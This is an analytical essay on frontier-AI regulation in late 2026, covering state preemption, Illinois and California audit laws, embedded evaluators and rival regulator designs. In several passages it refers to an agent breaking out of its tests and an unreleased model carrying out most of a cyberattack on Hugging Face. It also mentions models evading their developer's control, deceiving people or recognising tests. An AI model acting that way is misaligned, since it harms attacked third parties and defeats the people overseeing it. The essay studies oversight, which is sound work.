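Every American disclosure law now in force or about to take effect is a state law, which Congress could override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

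An executive order can't repeal a state law, but political pressure has had some effect. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends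 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress does have that power, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

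On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in place. Courts could find it hard to decide which laws qualify. New York's 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than California's 15 days. But if the federal law required a report within five days of any break-in, New York's law would set a shorter deadline but miss most break-ins, because it covers so few kinds of incident.

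Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, since following several different definitions costs money without making a model safer. So far the problem is smaller for frontier developers than for other AI businesses. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A long freeze would stop states from correcting definitions that already did not cover one major incident. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill and plans to bring it back, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

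The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress is therefore unlikely to pass a bill that simply cancels state laws. A bill that adds federal duties to state laws would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

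## Independent audits and outside evaluators

A developer that publishes a false account of its testing may get away with it, because most of the people who could contradict the account work for the developer. Outsiders can check the account by testing the model, auditing whether the company followed its own rules, or working inside the company for months as embedded evaluators.

In the opening example, an outside tester who had the agent for a few days might have seen it break out, but wouldn't have known that the company had planned six weeks of tests. An auditor would have found the plan and the missing results, though probably long after the launch. An embedded evaluator could have read the head of testing's warning the day it was written, if the company had given them access.

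| | Testing a model | Auditing compliance | Embedding an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider sees | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | Plans, test records and internal controls | Whatever the company opens up, possibly including unreleased models |
| When | Usually just before release | Once a year in Illinois, from 2028 | Continuously |
| What the public learns | What the tester's contract allows | In Illinois, a summary and a redacted report | What the evaluator's agreement allows |
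| Whether a bad finding delays a release | Only if the developer decides to wait | No | Only if the developer has agreed to wait |

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028.

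The auditor checks whether the developer wrote a safety framework, followed it, and published what the law requires. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test any model or decide whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promised only "appropriate testing" might therefore pass after one week of tests. However, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and could criticise them.

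The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. If the auditor finds a material deviation from the law's requirements, the report must describe it and the reasons for it. So if the company in the example had promised break-out tests in its framework, the report would have to explain why the company skipped them, which is more than a transparency report under California's SB 53 has to reveal.

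Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access, but the developer can also redact the copy it gives them, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the whole record. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1m, or $3m for a later violation. The Act doesn't require a developer to delay a release or fix the problem after a bad report.

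Lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The bill's House sponsor, Didech, said small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5. The specialists probably know more about models and the accountants more about checking records, but an auditor needs both skills.

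### California's registry and verifiers

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must be on a state register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor's report must describe its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any gaps in access. This would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but the auditor has to give the report only to the client.

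Registered auditors can't audit their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job there soon after signing a favourable report. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

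The other law, SB 813, concerns auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks, which it calls independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must write criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. Like the auditors in Illinois, they may accept payment from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

### Whether a certificate should protect a developer in court

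An early version of SB 813 offered developers much more legal protection. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage could then have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves their case. A later draft replaced that defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

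Neither protection survived in the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which makes an audit performed to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations similarly, as evidence of care that a jury can reject.

If the agent that wiped the supplier's records had been certified, the supplier could have lost its case under the first version, even with proof that the managers had read the warning and shipped it anyway. The presumption would have changed less than it might seem, because a plaintiff alleging negligence already has to prove it. Under the law as signed, the jury can hear about both the certificate and the warning.

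The best argument for a full defence is that developers would do a lot of testing to get one. The imaginary company with $900bn of assets and a 50% chance of losing them after a $4tn disaster waits only 1.6 months. Its delay and its remaining expected liability together cost it $3.6bn. The company would accept up to 3.6 months of tests for a certificate that removed all its liability. A certifier that insisted on 3.5 months would reduce the chance of disaster from 0.44% to 0.17%. The company would also know in advance how much testing was enough, which it can't learn from negligence law.

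But a certifier that asked for only one month would make matters worse. The company would launch after that month with a 0.61% chance of disaster and have no financial reason to do more. If it could choose between the two certifiers, it would choose the lenient one. Victims would also lose their compensation because of a private body's mistake.

Supporters of the defence can cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration approved individually before sale. But the agency is a public body that can refuse approval, whereas SB 813's certifiers would have been private organisations. California was probably right to drop the defence before anyone knew how strict the certifiers would be. A legislature could reconsider the defence later, perhaps for certifiers that the developer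 neither chooses nor pays, and deny it to companies that hid evidence from the certifiers.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay of 12 September 2026 asking the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could catch problems that an annual auditor would find too late. One at OpenAI might have learned in late May that agents were reaching the internet, or in June that staff had let a test continue after an alert. But OpenAI's employees already knew these things, so an outsider would have made a difference only by persuading managers to stop or by telling someone who could force them to.

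The terms of access therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI, for example, set the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation and could redact the report. An evaluator who stays for a year also gets to know the staff and may become reluctant to embarrass them. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors at nuclear plants after at most seven years. But its inspectors work for the government, so a plant's owner can't end their contracts.

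On 29 September Anthropic and OpenAI signed a broader but less demanding commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them
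- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord doesn't require the outsider to work inside the company. It also doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can make its own arrangements. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

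The board committee could still make some difference, because if shareholders sued in Delaware, directors would find it hard to deny receiving a serious warning from their own auditor. But none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or delay a release.

As of early December 2026, no American law required developers to admit embedded evaluators. AP reports that the leading proposals in Congress include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, which could make commitments like the September pledges mandatory. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

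### When the company chooses its auditor

Illinois and California both adopted a ban on tying an auditor's fee to the result, but auditors still face pressure because the developer can hire somebody else next year. If an auditor makes $4m a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years, a critical report puts $20m at risk. A lenient report costs the auditor nothing unless somebody discovers the truth. The developer can also ask several firms how they would interpret a vague promise before hiring one.

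There are few frontier AI developers, so an auditor that offends one has few other potential clients. Concern for its reputation is supposed to keep an auditor strict anyway, since a damaged reputation can destroy it, but this didn't make Arthur Andersen strict enough with Enron. The accounting firm approved the energy company's misleading accounts and collapsed after Enron did. It had earned about $52m from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting.

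### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about this conflict of interest comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, where certain plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions.

The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, and the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the new system, plants got an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these rechecks.

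Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), when about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

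The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This was a modest drop compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on the worst polluters, including closure. An honest audit of an AI developer might change less if the worst consequence is a $1m fine.

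The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of each. A legislature that copied only the cheapest change might get much less honesty than one that copied them all.

### What could work for AI

Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. It would have to amend the law, which currently leaves developers to hire their own auditors.

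Auditors could also be assigned to developers at random, but this is harder in such a small field. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for one of the developers, and a company will object to showing its secrets to someone who recently advised a rival. The state could exclude firms with conflicts of interest and choose at random from the rest. Even with only three firms left, the developer couldn't promise next year's work to its favorite.

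Rechecks would work well for records. A second auditor can use the same logs to establish whether the break-out tests took place in week four, who saw the results, and whether the company tested the version it released. A second auditor can also repeat some model tests. This is in one respect easier than rechecking a chimney's emissions, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model for the second test.

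The comparison fails when an auditor has to judge how dangerous a model is. Gujarat had a legal limit on particulates per cubic metre of gas, and two competent engineers should get similar readings from the same chimney. No instrument measures the chance that an agent will attack a stranger's computer. Two good evaluators may disagree because they gave the agent different tools, or because it recognised one of the tests. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would have reason to stick to familiar tests and avoid unusual ones that might reveal a new danger. A state could reasonably pay auditors for accuracy about what a company did, but shouldn't yet pay them for the accuracy of their risk estimates.

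### Annual audits and frequent releases

Developers in 2026 release new models every few weeks, and an annual audit can't keep up. Suppose the company in the example ships its agent on 10 January 2028. The Illinois Act requires it to hire an auditor that year but sets no date for the report. The company could hire the auditor in December, receive the report in February 2029 and publish it in March, 14 months after the launch. If it released a model every six weeks, it would have released about ten more by then.

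The audit could still affect those later launches. Managers who know that someone will compare their test plan with the results have a reason to finish the tests, or at least to record why they didn't. But that threat is weak if they care much more about this month's launch than about next year's report.

Requiring an audit before release would solve the timing problem. Tam reports that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before deployment, though none had become law by late November 2026. A full audit before every release would take too long and would tempt developers to describe new models as minor updates. Instead, the annual audit could examine the company's procedures, and a short check could precede each major release. The auditor would then confirm that the company had run all its planned tests on the version it was about to release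 and had dealt with any serious warnings.

Such a check would cost the imaginary company about $100m if it took three days. For a model that could cause $400bn of harm, the check would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that harm by 0.025 percentage points. The first month of testing reduces that chance by 0.39 points, so the check would pay for itself if it stopped the company from skipping that month in one in sixteen launches.

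A release check would also put the auditor under much more pressure than an annual audit. A refusal to sign would cost the company $1bn a month, while a critical annual report would cause it only mild embarrassment. If the company still chose and paid its auditor, it would have an even stronger reason to look for an agreeable one, so central payment and random assignment would matter more for release checks.

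A check at release would also miss unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Illinois Act defines deployment as making a model available to others, except mainly for research or evaluation. To cover dangerous internal work, the check would have to come earlier, for example before a developer first runs a new model as an agent without its usual safeguards.

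## Public bodies with power to inspect, fine or stop a release

A public body can employ its own experts, demand documents before anything has gone wrong and, in some designs, block a release itself. An auditor's warning, by contrast, delays a launch only if someone with power acts on it, and a judge can order a company to wait only after somebody sues. By early December 2026 the European Union had such a public body for the most capable models. The United States had only proposals for one, though its government had already restricted two companies' models.

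### The choices that define a regulator

The company in the opening example shipped its agent after one week of a six-week test plan. A regulator that can act only on products already on sale would have been too late to stop the release. One that checks models just before release might have noticed the missing tests, but it would not have seen the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the hacking in July. A regulator needs power over training and internal deployment to reach a model like that.

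The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge were. The developer can then release the model if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe.

A regulator may also be too busy to decide on a release. The law can then either let the model launch without a review or make it wait for a decision. A deadline shortens the wait but can rush the reviewers. A regulator funded by developers may hesitate to offend them, while one funded by the government may struggle to match the salaries developers pay engineers.

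Developers can nearly always appeal against an order to stop a release, but the people it endangers can rarely appeal against a decision to let it go ahead. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

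The table compares five designs. One, the European Commission's AI Office, already exists. The FRONTIER Act would let an official issue emergency orders, and the Sanders-Casar bill would create a licensing agency. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The last is an accident investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

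| | AI Office | Emergency order | Licensing agency | Industry-funded regulator | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Mostly once a model is on the EU market | Training, internal use or release | Every stage | Up to 30 days before release | After an accident |
| Who must prove their case | The office | The Secretary of Commerce | Probably the developer | The developer, once the test is compulsory | Nobody, since it only looks for causes |
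| If it stays silent | The model launches | The model launches | The pause continues | The model launches, at least while the test is voluntary | The model stays on sale |
| Deadline | None for most decisions | 45 days to replace a provisional order | None announced | 30 days | None; often takes one to two years |
| Who pays | The EU budget | The government, partly through fees | Not announced | Mostly developers | The government |
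| Who can appeal | The developer, to the EU's courts | The developer | Not announced | Not announced | Nobody needs to, since it can't give orders |

### The European Union's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If its tests raise a serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall the model.

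The Commission can fine a large developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, refusing access, or giving a misleading answer. The office has begun by issuing its first binding requests for information. This may be its most useful power in a case about haste, because it can ask for the original test plan and compare it with the results.

The EU's AI Office doesn't approve models. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice send it a report before each release and can launch if the office doesn't react. The Commission also tends to work slowly. It opened a case against the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120m, two years later. An AI developer could release a dozen models in that time. The Commission can restrict a model faster than it can fine a developer,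 but it still has to gather evidence first.

Expertise is another constraint. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, only some of whom work on the most capable models, and it competes for evaluators with companies that pay far more. Political pressure could also weaken the office. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Politicians can therefore misuse a regulator by stopping it from acting as well as by directing it against a particular target. Even a bold decision would apply only to the European market, so a developer could keep training and using the same model in California.

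### Emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

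| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on that request |
| 45 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order or a renewal requires a written finding based on the facts at that time. In the $4tn example, the right delay was six months, so the Secretary would have to renew the order once.

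The fine for disobeying the order is up to $10m per violation per day. For a single violation, ignoring the order for a month would cost the imaginary company at most about $300m, while waiting would cost it $1bn, so the fine alone would not stop it. The stronger threats are that a court must order compliance once the government shows a violation, and that anyone who wilfully breaks the order, or directs others to, faces up to ten years in prison.

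The bill allows an order only if a model poses a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm on the scale used in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of property damage). The model must also be helping with a weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Developers, however, must report any loss of control, even a harmless one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about the bill, argues that officials would learn about many incidents but could act only on very large ones.

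The bill's wording may allow more than that. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic *risk*, so the disaster need not be close. If tests of the actual model suggested a 1% chance of a $4tn disaster, the Secretary could argue that a material risk was already present. The developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. In the Hugging Face case, the Secretary could easily have shown an unsupervised cyberattack, but would have had to explain why the next one might do a thousand times more damage.

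Officials who have the power to stop a product don't always use it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the underlying fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency could have grounded the plane but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first. An official who stops a product faces an angry company immediately, while the people who will die if it isn't stopped don't yet know they will be its victims.

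The opposite danger is that an official uses the power against a company the president dislikes. To guard against this, the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. Only the federal court in Washington, D.C. can review an order, and it can overturn a final one that is arbitrary or unlawful. But no court can review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. A groundless provisional order could therefore cost the imaginary company about $1.5bn in 45 days. The Secretary, who is a politician, makes the final decision and must consult a specialised under secretary but can ignore the advice.

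That under secretary would also have many other duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists them, and they include licensing verification organisations, writing rules for them, reading incident reports and collecting fees. The bill gives the new office only 180 days to write its first regulations. An office that is still hiring would struggle to produce the evidence for an emergency order.

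### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico reported, citing three people familiar with the effort, that Anthropic had shown lawmakers its own draft bill. The bill's triggers are similar, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1bn. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

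The main difference is that the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself but would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The judge would check the government's evidence before the company lost any money, which would help protect against political misuse. But the government would probably need more proof, and the model could stay in use while the judge considered the case.

Under the reported draft, outside evaluators would assess each developer periodically and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. If they assessed a developer every six months and a dangerous behaviour appeared the day after they finished, the 72 hours might not start for half a year. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a similar 72-hour rule in the FRONTIER Act, though that Act would give evaluators access to records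 at any time.

VandeHei and Allen reported in July that Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could immediately block a model's release. Anthropic's draft is much weaker. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that critics doubt anyone would use the power it grants to block a model, and that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. The draft is a bargaining position, but it is still useful evidence of what a developer prefers when it writes the terms.

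Both proposals would stop other federal officials from suspending a model on their own authority. The FRONTIER Act's ban includes the president, but only when the stated ground is an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration determined to act against one company might cite a different ground.

### A licensing agency

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up "model review processes", according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down. A company that tried to evade the rules could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

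Under this design, a model stays paused even if nobody at the agency is willing to stop it. Developers also have a strong reason to want the agency staffed and funded. But the summary includes no deadline for reviews, no appeal process and no explanation of what a developer would have to prove. If Congress created the agency but refused to fund it, the temporary pause could last indefinitely.

The ban's scope is also uncertain. The summary's definition of superintelligence covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that some models already on sale in 2026 qualify. Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

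The obvious drawback of licensing is the queue for review. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and the agency can review 30. If developers can launch without a response from the agency, ten models will launch unreviewed. If they need its explicit approval, ten models will wait, and at a cost of $1bn per model per month, their developers will lose $10bn a month in total. The delay makes a model safer only if its developer keeps testing it in the meantime.

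An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require federal review without a general pause. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme, with fines of at least $1m a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. At the minimum fine, a month of noncompliance would cost the imaginary company $30m, about 3% of what it would lose by waiting.

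### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Legislators can shorten queues by setting deadlines, but these may put a regulator under pressure to decide quickly, as the FDA's experience shows. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted goals for how fast it would decide, eventually ten months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. A drug isn't automatically approved if the FDA misses the deadline, but an agency that keeps missing deadlines has to answer to Congress and to the companies that pay the fees.

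In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drug approvals clustered in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the maker for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

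Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, the central estimate would imply about 10% for the drugs approved near a deadline, but the true figure could be from under 3% to about 36%.

FDA staff disputed the result in a letter to the journal later that year, saying that the researchers' data contained errors and that the agency's own records didn't show the pattern. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their main finding. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger analysis, which again linked approvals just before a deadline with more withdrawals and safety warnings. It also suggested that deadlines had left reviewers less time for discussions late in the process.

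Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more problems afterwards. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after missing its deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. The evidence is good enough to justify caution about a 30-day limit on reviewing a frontier model. Letting the agency extend a review if it publishes its reasons would be safer, because reviewers with an unanswered question would have an alternative to approval.

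### Whether licences protect large developers

Licensing is usually easier for a rich company. A $20m review would cost Anthropic less than three hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it might bankrupt a start-up. The incumbents would also help write the rules, since they know the most about the technology.

Careful thresholds answer much of this objection. The FRONTIER Act requires continuous outside assessments only of developers with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years. Its emergency orders apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a small developer can still be ordered to stop even though it avoids most of the paperwork. A start-up that builds on another company's model would rarely need a licence under a sensible version of any of these designs.

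### An industry-funded regulator

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund and must obey. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of tests before release. The tests would check for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that an agent deceives people or gets around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

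Demis Hassabis expects industry money to pay for expert staff and enough computing to run large tests, which is a serious answer to the problem of expertise. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea and that even David Sacks, who generally opposes technology regulation, said it had merit. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). It was still only an idea on 2 December, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Mark Zuckerberg had told Trump it was flawed.

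FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can also label risky brokers "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year it had that power. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in investment disputes, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

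The comparison also leaves out the legal backing that FINRA depends on. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC has to approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. A new AI body would have no such laws to enforce, so a developer in a hurry could decline to submit its model. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who wants a clear plan for moving from voluntary tests to compulsory ones.

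Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. That would address the race directly, but competitors who agree to hold back their products could be breaking antitrust law. This power too would therefore probably need authorization from Congress, or at least close government supervision.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They would use only non-industry money to define "safe", but let developers pay for shared testing equipment. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. The access would cover models used only internally, which Hassabis's 30-day review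 would miss. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

Industry can fund a regulator without controlling it. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, but the companies don't sit on a board that governs the agency, and they owe the fees whatever it decides. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. A similar rule for AI would help, but it would have to define "public" carefully because so many AI experts have worked for a developer or hope to.

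### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

A regulator that lacks experts may let a company check its own products. The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to certify parts of their own planes on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it to move the tail's stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA staff didn't know about the change or understand its importance. On both flights that crashed, a faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

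The people who acted for the FAA at Boeing were still Boeing employees. In 2020, a House committee investigation disclosed the results of a 2016 internal survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress then made it illegal to interfere with such employees and gave the FAA more control over who was chosen for the role.

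The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became very safe, but in the MAX case it had delegated so much that it could no longer tell which changes mattered. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake if it accepted a developer's test report on an early version of a model and wasn't told that training had continued. FINRA employs its own examiners, so Hassabis's proposal is less exposed to this problem than Europe's arrangement, in which developers mostly test their own models and report the results.

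### An accident investigator

The NTSB investigates why accidents happened and recommends changes, mostly to regulators and companies, but it cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. It can issue subpoenas, and it decides for itself what to investigate. The Transportation Department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but can refuse them. The board says recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations.

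A similar body for AI would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack because, unlike the METR and Redwood investigators, it could have demanded the messages from May and June and published its findings without the company's redactions.

Companies might cooperate more readily with an investigator than with a prosecutor. Under federal law, the parties to a lawsuit for damages can use the underlying facts from an NTSB investigation as evidence, but not the NTSB's conclusions. Victims lose some useful evidence under this rule, but engineers can speak more freely about what went wrong.

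The drawback is that a full NTSB investigation commonly takes one to two years, by which time a developer would have replaced the model several times. The board can make urgent recommendations sooner, but it needs a body to send them to, which in aviation is usually the FAA. No American regulator has the corresponding job for AI, so an investigator would have to rely on developers to take its advice.

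The NTSB's independence isn't guaranteed either. The president nominates its five members, and in May 2025 Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown. Still, a hostile government could do less harm with an investigator than with any of the other four designs, because the worst an investigator can do is publish a bad report.

### What the US government has done without a new law

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

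These events show that the government can stop a release quickly. Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI, by comparison, was still pending after 45 days. But export law restricts sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners, and contains no test for whether a developer has done enough safety work. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

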